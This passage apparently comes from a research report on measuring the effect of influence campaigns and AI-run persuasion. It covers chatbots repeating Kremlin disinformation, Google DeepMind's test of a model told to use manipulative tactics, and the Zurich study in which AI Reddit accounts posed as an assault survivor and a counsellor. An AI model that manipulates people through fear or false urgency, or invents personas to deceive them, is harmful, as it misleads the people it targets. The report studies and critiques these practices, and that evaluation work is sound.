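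Politicians have picked up the stories. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine, and according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), JD Vance repeated another of the network's inventions. Greene already opposed the funding, so the story gave her a new argument but perhaps didn't change any vote in Congress. Warren and colleagues also note that support for Ukraine has fallen among Republicans but not Democrats, though they acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether the campaign contributed. Republican leaders' own criticism of the war is an obvious alternative explanation.

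The two sides disagree less about the data than about whether attention leads to changes in policy, which neither has measured. Researchers could extend the Clemson method to test this by counting how often members of Congress mentioned Ukrainian corruption before and after each story, and checking whether those who did changed how they voted. Without a test like this, a campaign could count as a success because people noticed it, even if it had no effect on policy.

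### Supporters and sceptics

A campaign may also aim to mobilise people who already agree with it. IRA posts were concentrated among strong Republicans, which made persuasion less likely but would have suited an attempt to get those Republicans to vote. Bail and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that IRA accounts got American activists to attend rallies. Eady and colleagues tested part of this idea with a broader measure that also counted people who abstained or voted for a third party, and again found no benefit to Trump. Their survey could still have missed a small effect on turnout, and the petition experiments showed that messages can increase action among supporters without changing anyone's opinion.

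A campaign may also try to lower trust. An operator who can't make people believe a particular story may settle for making them doubt every source, or the election itself. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's social media campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to question Trump's victory and perhaps made later claims of voter fraud easier to accept. They did not test this. If they are right, journalists and officials who exaggerate a campaign's power help it lower trust.

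### Answers from chatbots

A campaign can also try to get its claims into chatbots' answers and the AI summaries above search results.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which analyses disinformation in online media, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The questions in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) were about "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media don't. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it hadn't, so there was no mainstream report of it for a model to find.

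Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, but these figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%, while Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Claude therefore stated the claim as fact in about 20% of all 128 answers and Mistral in about 34%, which is still worrying but much lower than 70%.

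GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, and a different 16 could have given quite different percentages.

GDI also chose questions on which the models were likely to fail. People would ask about the capture of Volnoye only if they had heard of it, and the test didn't measure how many people ask such questions or believe the answers. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two findings are compatible if those narratives were better known and reliable sources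 had already refuted them. A propagandist would then do better with an obscure claim, though fewer people would ask about it.

Keeping the sites out of Claude's search results didn't clearly reduce its agreement with their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers instead of 30. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show any difference. The claims may have spread to other sites, or the wording of the question may have been enough to lead the model to agree.

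### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with nearly 23% of the vote. President Klaus Iohannis then declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had organised thousands of social media accounts to promote Georgescu on platforms such as TikTok and Telegram (Newsday, 2024). Two days later, just before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

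Later inquiries strengthened the evidence that a campaign existed. In September 2025, Romania's general prosecutor, Alex Florența, blamed a "hybrid war" by Russia. Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania's annulled election* summarises the prosecutors' findings. Advertising companies had allegedly built a network of fake pages, AI-generated content and cloned news sites, which included more than 2,000 Facebook pages. The network first used anti-government material to gather receptive audiences, then switched to supporting Georgescu closer to polling day.

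Neither the prosecutors nor the court showed how many votes the operation moved. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the operation would have had to win him hundreds of thousands of votes to put him in the second round. That is more plausible in Romania than in a US general election, because campaigns tend to have larger effects where voters have less information. Georgescu was little known and had no party, and there were 13 candidates.

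But the result also has good domestic explanations. Many Romanians felt shut out of economic opportunity, and the runner-up, Elena Lasconi, was also an outsider who campaigned against corruption. A surge in support for Georgescu on TikTok could have been partly a result of his popularity as well as a cause of it. To separate cause from result, researchers would have needed something like Eady and colleagues' data, with voters' opinions before the campaign and a record of what appeared in those voters' feeds.

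The annulment doesn't show how many votes the videos changed. The judges responded to evidence about what the campaign's organisers had done, which would have been the same whether the videos had changed 500 votes or 500,000. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in March 2025 that courts should annul an election only if irregularities can be shown to have affected the outcome. It considered this especially hard to show for online campaigning.

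Even the legal grounds for the annulment are now in dispute. In November 2026, President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election, said the court had annulled the original vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He clarified the same day that this was strictly a legal point and didn't rule out a Russian attempt to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, 2026, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*). A court can establish that a campaign had undeclared spending without knowing whether the money won any votes. Dan has promised a detailed report on the annulment since taking office but has repeatedly delayed it. Prosecutors opened a criminal file on the annulment in July 2026, after 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*).

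The annulment may have helped Georgescu's cause more than the second round would have. In a poll shortly afterwards, 62% of Romanians called it a bad decision. By January 2026, Georgescu was the country's most trusted political figure, at 36%, and the far-right party AUR, which describes the annulment as a coup, led voting intentions with about 38%. Trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35% to about 28% between July 2025 and January 2026, though austerity and political instability probably explain part of that fall. If Russia's aim was to make Romanians distrust their elections, the annulment, an official response to the campaign, may have advanced that aim more than the campaign's posts did.

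### The 2026 midterms

A month after the US midterm elections of November 2026, the public evidence about foreign campaigns still mainly covers what their operators did, such as Doppelgänger's quote-posts on X. No published study seems to have estimated the campaigns' effect on opinions or votes.

The delay is normal. Bail and colleagues published two years after their surveys, and Eady and colleagues six years after the election they studied. Such studies can't be started after a campaign, because they need people's opinions from before it, the contents of their feeds, and a list of the operators' accounts, which the platform has to supply. If nobody recruited a suitable group of voters in the spring of 2026, researchers may never learn how foreign posts affected voters' opinions.

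The Clemson method is much easier to apply late because it mainly requires post counts, which commercial monitoring tools can still provide for X, and a list of fabricated stories with distinctive words. It could show whether an invented story about a Senate candidate took over part of the conversation in October, and for how long, but not whether the candidate lost any votes because of it.

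## Testing AI-run campaigns on human participants

In an experiment, researchers decide who encounters a campaign and when, so they don't have to rely on someone having surveyed the right people before it began.

Researchers can test AI-run campaigns on people in four main ways, each closer to real conditions than the last. They can have a model try to influence people in a controlled conversation, release a campaign on a private social network, change what volunteers see in their real feeds, or give the same campaign job to teams of people with and without a model. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but so far only with part of a campaign or a harmless substitute for one.

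### A conversation with something at stake

A safety test can use the format of the AI persuasion experiments but record an outcome closer to the feared harm, such as whether people part with money. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe such a test, which Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. The test consisted of nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can weigh.

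Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then talked for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another third talked with a model that also had a hidden goal, but whose instructions prohibited deception and didn't call for manipulation. The rest read flip cards that favoured one side.

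Everyone then gave their position again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (in the US, $3) to a civic organisation. In the finance studies, they could stake a bonus on the investment plan they had just made, and in the health studies, they could trade a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictional. Participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up, and were told the truth at the end through a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

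The model was most effective in finance, where both versions changed more people's plans than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. In the policy studies, both versions changed more views than the cards and won more petition signatures, but didn't significantly raise donations. Results were weakest in health, where only the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain this. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment measures the model's effect beyond that of biased reading material, so a model that only matched the cards could still have moved many people.

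Akbulut and colleagues also had a second language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief or behaviour, while disparaging an outside group was correlated with more. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Even so, counting manipulative messages would be a poor way to estimate how many people a model could influence.

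Manipulative tactics were more common with simulated participants than with real ones, so a simulated audience can distort a model's behaviour as well as its measured effect. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a reassuring result in one country may not hold in another.

A controlled conversation is cheap to run because it takes minutes, and fairly safe because researchers can correct false impressions straight away. Like the other AI persuasion experiments, it guarantees the model a listener and leaves out nearly everything else a campaign has to do. Akbulut and colleagues note that they tested the model as a manipulator and did not assess its use as a tool for producing campaign material.

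### An enclosed social network

In the second design, researchers build a private platform, invite consenting people to use it and place campaign accounts among them. Surveys before and after show whether opinions moved, and the platform's records show who posted what.

For *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues built a private social network, Magpie Social, from the open-source software Mastodon. Americans spent three days there discussing transgender rights, climate change, AI, and Israel and Palestine. The 311 people who finished each belonged to one of three networks. In two of them, the researchers secretly ran six accounts that published 100 prepared posts, with right-wing talking points in one network and left-wing ones in the other. The third had no such accounts. People wrote and ran the campaigns, so the study tested the setting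 rather than an AI operator.

Participants answered 48 questions about their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjustment for their initial answers, those in the right-wing network ended up 1.32 points further right than those in the control network. They also rated agreement among Americans 4.6 points lower. The left-wing campaign had no detectable effect on beliefs. Less than 5% of the posts came from the campaign, and many participants may have missed those posts because the feed showed the newest ones first.

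The evidence for the shift is weaker than it looks because each condition had only one network, and each network ran in a different week. Participants replied to each other, so one heated argument or news story could have moved a whole network, but the analysis treats all 311 people as independent. Alister and colleagues say that no major political event occurred during the experiment, which ran between 5 August and 7 September 2024. The Democratic convention took place from 19 to 22 August, though it may have fallen outside the three weeks they used. Separating a campaign's effect from the quirks of one group would take many small networks, some with the campaign and some without.

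Other experiments have mixed human participants with AI accounts. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of participants chose to follow an AI account at least once, and more than half of those followed it in all three rounds. The account was designed to make their beliefs more accurate, and it did, even though participants were partly aware that a bot was present. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) describes Spark Social, a phone app whose users believe they are meeting other people, although a language model writes all the other accounts' posts. This lets the experimenters choose the job and politics of each simulated person. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction* (2025), participants rated the realism of a network of AI agents at 4.47 on average, only slightly above the scale's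 midpoint of 4.

Enclosed platforms are attractive because researchers control how they are set up and run. Researchers don't need permission from a social media company, outsiders can't come across the campaign, and everything can be deleted afterwards. Researchers can also run a second network without the campaign as a comparison.

Participants in these tests have no friends on the platform, no reputation to protect and no history with the other accounts. Magpie, a mock platform, had no recommendation algorithm. The researchers chose its topics and paid people to use it for at least 30 minutes a day, and 311 of the 353 who accepted the invitation completed the study. A real campaign's audience is more like the one on another mock platform, which carried influence campaigns on four topics. Only 86 of its 225 recruits were active and only 32 took part every day, according to *Human, AI, and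 Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026).

The main risks to participants are that they leave with false beliefs or have an unpleasant week. Some left-leaning participants disliked the right-wing Magpie network, even though the researchers had ruled out insults for ethical reasons. The campaign accounts also didn't coordinate with or amplify each other. These limits probably made the campaign weaker than a real one, though paying participants for their attention probably had the opposite effect.

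### A change to real feeds

In the third design, volunteers stay on the platforms they already use and install a browser extension that can reorder, remove or add posts before they see the page.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of consenting Americans for six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Four were meant to reduce hostility between the parties, for example by moving insulting posts further down. The fifth added news from a politically balanced set of outlets to improve people's knowledge of the news. Across the five, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. On a broader index of hostility, the effect was 0.027 standard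 deviations. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point change with an experiment by Piccardi and co-authors (*Science*, 2025), in which ten days of changes to X feeds narrowed the gap by 2.1 points.

The same extension could insert a campaign's posts into half the volunteers' feeds. A safer version would remove a known campaign's posts from half the feeds, so nobody would see more propaganda than they otherwise would. But removal can only affect people the campaign reaches. The median American in Eady and colleagues' study had no Russian posts in their feed in the last month of the 2016 election campaign, so removal would have changed nothing for most volunteers.

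A feed experiment measures the effect of posts that compete with news, football and posts from friends, and it can run for months. It doesn't test whether a campaign could get its posts into the feed, because the extension inserts them. Other users also can't reply to an inserted post, since they never see it. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that the dropouts differed between groups.

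This design is the first of the four to affect people who never agreed to take part. A volunteer might pass an inserted falsehood on to friends. The extension also recorded 196 million items from volunteers' feeds, most of which other people wrote.

### Operator teams with and without a model

In an uplift trial, researchers randomize the operators' access to a model rather than the messages the audience sees. All teams get the same job, time and budget, but only some get a model. The researchers then show every team's work to comparable audiences. Safety researchers already run similar trials in other fields. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without access to language models.

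The closest example to an influence campaign comes from advertising. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared pairs of people with pairs of one person and one AI, then ran their advertisements in the field. The pairs with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. Overall, the two sets of advertisements performed about equally well. Measuring output alone would have shown a large uplift, but not whether the individual advertisements were more effective.

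A follow-up, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), shows how to connect a team's work to a real audience. Its 1,258 participants each worked with an AI partner for 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers ran 1,152 of the 7,266 advertisements on X in 400 non-overlapping areas, so they could trace responses to particular advertisements. Clicks measure attention rather than belief, but the same arrangement would work with opinion surveys in each area.

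Recruiting operators seems feasible. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities built AI bots to support rival candidates in a mock election. The bots wrote just over 7 million posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. Because the voters were 4,000 simulated citizens and no team had to work without AI, the contest can't show whether real people would have changed their votes or what AI added. The scoring rewarded engagement as well as changed opinions, and most teams prioritized volume. Operators in an uplift trial will likewise pursue whatever earns them a prize, so researchers should reward changes in opinion if that is what they want to measure.

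Without a trial, researchers have to compare a real operation before and after it adopted AI. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports on such a study. After adopting AI, the operation published more articles on more topics, and readers found them as persuasive and credible as before. The operators could have changed their staff or methods at the same time, which random assignment would control for.

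Uplift trials with students and hired freelancers may not show how much a model would help a state agency with years of practice, since it may help beginners more than experts. Having few teams also makes the results less reliable. If ten teams have a model and ten don't, one gifted team can skew the result, and showing the teams' work to a million more people won't fix that. A trial could also train people to run influence campaigns and leave usable material behind, which is a good reason to give the teams a harmless goal and a closed audience.

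### Fair comparisons

Comparing an AI-run campaign with no campaign shows whether the campaign had an effect, but not whether using AI contributed to it. Testing that requires a human-run campaign with the same budget, number of accounts and running time. The experiment also needs a harmless campaign, perhaps one promoting a public park, to measure how active new accounts affect a network regardless of what they post. Magpie's control network had no extra accounts and was quieter than the other two, so the comparison mixes the effect of right-wing content with the effect of livelier argument.

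Researchers should also decide in advance which outcomes they will test. An experimenter who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level can expect one false positive even if the campaign had no effect. Alister and colleagues made six comparisons, testing beliefs and two perceptions of the country for each of two campaigns, and three were significant. After a simple correction for six tests, only the shift in beliefs remains significant, and only barely. They describe the plan they set in advance as exploratory.

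Velez and colleagues registered their plan for the stealth chatbot experiment before collecting any outcome data and listed six departures from it. One was cancelling a second survey, due four weeks after the first, because the initial effect was so small. This saved money, but the experiment can't show how long the larger effect of the open conversation lasted. Since much of a persuasion effect can fade within a month, researchers should include a delayed follow-up in the original budget.

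Besides belief, researchers should measure trust in other people and in the platform. Stray and colleagues found that their altered feeds raised trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100. Records of what appeared on each person's screen, and for how long, are just as important. If opinions don't move, researchers can use those records to tell whether people rejected the message or never saw it.

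### How many people it takes

Small effects need very large experiments. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as support for a policy, the number required is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

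Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares saying yes in the two groups, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. If support is 50% in one group and 51% in the other, each group needs 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,200 people.

Detecting a 1-point effect takes about 39,000 people per group if everyone assigned to the campaign sees it. If only one in ten do, a 1-point effect on viewers becomes a 0.1-point difference between the groups. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting it takes 100 times as many people, or about 3.9 million per group.

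| Effect on people who see the campaign | People per group if all see it | People per group if one in ten see it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 39,200 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 157,000 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 436,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 3.9 million |

The numbers in the last column are a large part of the appeal of enclosed platforms. Magpie paid each participant up to $38.25. At that maximum, two groups of 39,200 would cost about $3 million, and two groups of 3.9 million would cost about $300 million. Recruiting that many people may be harder than paying them. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and had 3,160 people to randomise. At that rate, two groups of 39,200 would take more than 120 million invitations.

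Researchers can bring these numbers down, for example by surveying people beforehand and adjusting for their earlier answers. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the estimate for a yes-or-no question had a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.36 percentage points. Without the adjustment, comparing groups of that size would have given a standard error of about 2 points. The adjustment therefore improved precision roughly as much as doubling the sample would have.

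Researchers can use the harmless campaign to reduce the number of participants even further. If it attracts the same kind of viewer as the persuasive campaign, they can compare only the people who viewed the campaign they were assigned. They then need 39,200 viewers per group, which means assigning 392,000 people to each campaign instead of 3.9 million.

Other features also increase the number of participants needed. People on the same network influence each other, so they provide less information than the same number of strangers. Suppose networks have 100 members each and 1% of the variation in opinion lies between networks. The required sample then rises from 39,200 to about 78,000 people per group, spread over 780 separate networks. Comparing two campaigns with each other takes even more people. If a human-run campaign moves opinion by 1 point and an AI-run one by 1.2, detecting the difference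 takes about 980,000 people per group, even if all of them are watching.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided many of these compromises by not telling participants about the experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts made more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

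The researchers compared three kinds of AI reply: generic ones, ones in the forum's usual style, and ones personalised to the target's age, gender and political orientation, as inferred from their public Reddit history. People on the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, and the AI accounts received 137. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives success rates of 18% for the personalised replies, slightly less for the next-best approach, and about 3% for human users.

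Those figures don't show that AI is six times as persuasive as people, because nobody assigned the human users to answer the same posts or asked them to put in the same effort, and some were probably making passing remarks. The forum's members had also asked strangers to change their minds, which few targets of an influence campaign do. But unlike participants in paid studies, the experiment's targets were using a real forum for their own reasons and believed they were arguing with people.

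Members and moderators objected to that deception. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its moderators called the project psychological manipulation. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The university at first described the risks as minimal.

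In a planned prompt quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the researchers forbade the AI to lie about facts and real events but allowed it to invent a persona with past experiences. This distinction is hard to defend. Whether a commenter survived a sexual assault is a fact, and readers give weight to such a claim because they think it is true.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that researchers have to inform participants even about low risks, because people who take part in a study are providing a service. Some questions may be impossible to answer with consent, since people who know about a bot behave differently, but the researchers had less intrusive options. As the moderators pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws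 fire for ethics concerns* (2025), OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. That method measures less than a live experiment but doesn't deceive anyone.

The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, so the experiment harmed the forum without producing the finished study that was supposed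 to justify it.

### What protection costs

Researchers can do much better than this, but each safeguard makes the results harder to apply to a real campaign.

Asking for consent lets people refuse, but it also puts those who accept on their guard. General wording helps with this. Everyone in Magpie read that "there's some chance that a person might have a hidden agenda", but not whether anyone did. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Such warnings could still weaken a campaign, as specific warnings about ChatGPT's political bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Consent also changes who takes part. People who let researchers alter their feed for six months may be more trusting than average, and so perhaps easier to mislead.

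Debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception afterwards, can correct false beliefs. A compulsory quiz like Google DeepMind's checks that people understood the explanation. But debriefing conflicts with delayed follow-up. If researchers debrief people on the last day, a survey a month later measures the combined effect of the campaign and the correction. If they wait until after the survey, they leave people misled for a month, and some will have dropped out and be hard to reach.

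Using invented issues ensures that nobody abandons a real medicine or votes differently because of the experiment. But it also means that participants have no prior knowledge of the issue and no loyalty to a party's or friend's opinion on it. AI has tended to change people's opinions more on unfamiliar subjects, so an experiment about an imaginary fund probably exaggerates the effect a campaign could have in a presidential race. Preventing participants from checking the claims elsewhere exaggerates it further.

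With a real but harmless topic, such as whether a city should plant more trees, participants still have some prior knowledge and can look things up. But few people would get angry about it, and nobody's identity depends on the answer. The experiment could therefore understate how well the same operators would do by stoking outrage over immigration.

These distortions run in different directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Researchers can measure some of them by randomising the safeguard. For example, they could give half the participants in a harmless campaign a specific warning about hidden accounts and the other half only a general one. The difference in opinion change between the groups would suggest how much the specific warning had weakened the campaign.

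## Linking sandbox scores to real outcomes and setting thresholds

Developers release new models every few weeks or months, too often for anyone to run an experiment on tens of thousands of people for each one. Sandbox tests are cheap enough to repeat for every release, and they could replace most human experiments if their scores reliably predicted the results. Medical researchers have relied on similar substitutes for decades and know how those substitutes fail.

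### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. A trial might need ten years to show that a drug prevents heart attacks, but only a few months to show that it lowers cholesterol. Surrogate endpoints were the basis for 45% of the new drug approvals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made between 2010 and 2012.

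A surrogate measure can improve while the real outcome gets worse. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of 1989 and its 1992 sequel, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but deaths linked to irregular heartbeats rose. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (2025) reports that fluoride treatment increased bone density in osteoporosis patients but also led to more fractures. It quotes the statistician Thomas Fleming's warning that "correlation does not make a surrogate". An irregular heartbeat can be a sign of danger even if suppressing it with a particular drug doesn't make the patient safer.

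In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. As *Informed decision‐making* (2022) explains, the surrogate has to capture everything about the treatment that affects the outcome. Applied to influence campaigns, the condition would be:

effect on people, given the score and the model = effect on people, given the score alone

In other words, once researchers know a campaign's sandbox score, learning which model ran it should not improve their forecast. Sandbox scores probably fail this test, because two models could manage their accounts equally well while one writes more convincing posts. Few medical surrogates do much better, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024) describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

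Researchers can use a weaker test, comparing many trials to see whether the drugs that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. The equivalent here is to compare sandbox scores and persuasiveness across many models. But a third factor can drive both measurements, a problem that *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* raises for drug trials. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so their sandbox scores and their persuasiveness might rise together even if the two are barely related. In that case, training a model specifically to recover from account suspensions would raise its score without making its posts more persuasive. A model that learned to post constantly might even score higher while putting readers off.

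In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed opinions most in surveys did not win the most signatures, so opinion change was a poor surrogate for action.

### A validation procedure

To find out whether sandbox scores predict influence, researchers would need a sandbox score and a measured effect on people for each of several models. Both tests should use the same version of each model, the same brief and tools, and the same number of accounts. If the sandbox tested a helpful-only model and the human experiment tested the fully trained one, the results could differ because the fully trained model refused some of the work.

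Existing data are far from enough to link sandbox scores to effects on people. Chen and colleagues measured the effects of seven models on people under shared conditions, but none of the seven appears in Anthropic's campaign results. Their models were also too similar in persuasiveness for a strong test. In the first experiment's conversations about college tuition, four models raised support by between 18.8 and 22.4 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.3 or 1.4 points. Chance error could account for up to about 60% of the variance between those four figures. If it did, even a sandbox score that tracked the models' true effects perfectly would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.6.

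A validation study would start by running perhaps 20 models from several developers through the sandbox, several times each. Some should be old or weak, because the study needs a wide range of scores. The researchers would finalize the scoring sheet at this point so that they couldn't adjust it later to fit the human results.

They would then choose eight or ten of the models, spread across the range of scores, and have each run a harmless campaign on a private social network with consenting participants. For each campaign, they would record how many posts stayed up, how many people saw them, and how far opinions differed from those on a matched network without the campaign, right after it ended and a month later.

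With both sets of results, the researchers could estimate a simple relation:

effect on people = a + b × sandbox score + model's own deviation

Here b is the extra effect associated with each additional point, and the deviation covers everything about a model that the score doesn't capture. If the deviations are large, the score predicts any single model's effect poorly, even if the average trend is clear. The number of models limits precision as much as the number of participants does. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.94. With 20 models, the range narrows to between 0.37 and 0.87.

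The human results could also improve the simulated audience. The researchers would show simulated users the same posts the participants saw and compare how much each group's opinions changed. If the simulated shift were consistently four times too large, they could divide it by four. In IO Factory, this would mean lowering the setting for how easily beliefs move. If the error varied widely between campaigns, they would have to rebuild the simulated users instead. They should leave a few campaigns out of the adjustment and use those to check it. Schroeder leaves this kind of validation to later work.

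The decisive step is to forecast a new model's effect before measuring it in people. The researchers would score the model in the sandbox, publish a predicted effect with a margin of error, and only then run the human experiment. The forecast should be more accurate than two simpler ones: one that assumes the new model will match the average of earlier models, and one based on its results on general capability tests. If it is no more accurate than the second, the sandbox adds nothing to the forecast. One correct forecast could be luck, so the researchers would have to repeat this for several models.

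Even a successful forecast would apply only to an enclosed platform, which is itself a surrogate for a real one. The FDA likewise accepts a surrogate for a particular context of use, and a blood test that works as a surrogate for one disease may be useless for another.

### Why saturation defeats the comparison

This invented example shows what happens when models score near the maximum. Suppose eight models have taken a test marked out of 32, and each has also run a campaign on human participants.

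| Older models: score | Effect on people (points) | Newer models: score | Effect on people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 31 | 3.7 |
| 26 | 2.5 | 32 | 2.9 |

If each measured effect has a standard error of 0.5 points, each extra point of score among the older models goes with about 0.1 points of additional effect. The plausible range is 0.02 to 0.17, which excludes zero, so the score is informative.

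The newer models' scores, which range from 30 to 32, are too close together to reveal a trend. The best-fitting line slopes downward, so the higher scorers appear slightly less influential, but the plausible range for the slope runs from about −0.9 to 0.5, so it could be negative or positive. Estimating the slope as precisely as for the older models would require 90 times as many participants per model.

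Combining all eight models would produce a convincing upward trend, but it would mostly reflect the difference between old and new models. It couldn't help a developer decide which of two models scoring 31 needed stricter safeguards. A validation study should therefore begin before most models reach the top of the scale, or use a harder test.

### Improvements that need no new science

Developers could make the scores more informative now by giving more weight to criteria that affect reach or persuasion. They could estimate the weights by disabling one skill at a time and measuring the effect in the sandbox. For example, account recovery would deserve many points if a model that can't replace suspended accounts reached 60% fewer simulated users, while posting at odd hours would deserve few if it made no difference. Fitting the weights to human results would be riskier because, with 32 criteria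 and only eight models, countless sets of weights would match the data perfectly and most would predict a ninth model's results poorly. Grouping the criteria into three or four stages would reduce that risk.

Researchers could also publish a separate result for each stage instead of one total: the share of posts that stayed up for a week, the number of simulated users who saw them, and the effect of a sample of posts on people in an ordinary survey experiment. The survey would be fairly cheap because it wouldn't need a private network. Platforms could then see whether a new model was better at evading suspensions or at writing, since the two require different defences.

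Harder levels would deal with saturation for a while. A better solution is a measure with no fixed maximum, such as how many simulated weeks a campaign survives as moderation becomes stricter. Developers could also have experienced investigators hunt for the model's accounts during the campaign.

A human baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. A model's 29.5 out of 32 would be alarming if a team of experienced social media managers scored 20 with the same tools and brief, but if they scored 31, the test might mainly measure ordinary competence. Recording the team's working hours would also show how much labour the model replaces. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already requires companies to report how evaluation scores compare with human baselines where these apply.

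For grading, developers could combine blind human graders with models from at least two other companies, and publish how often they all agree.

### Incident reports that match the tests

Takedown reports could show whether high-scoring models also do more in real operations, but investigators rarely describe an operation in terms that anyone can compare with a test. A common format would need at least these fields:

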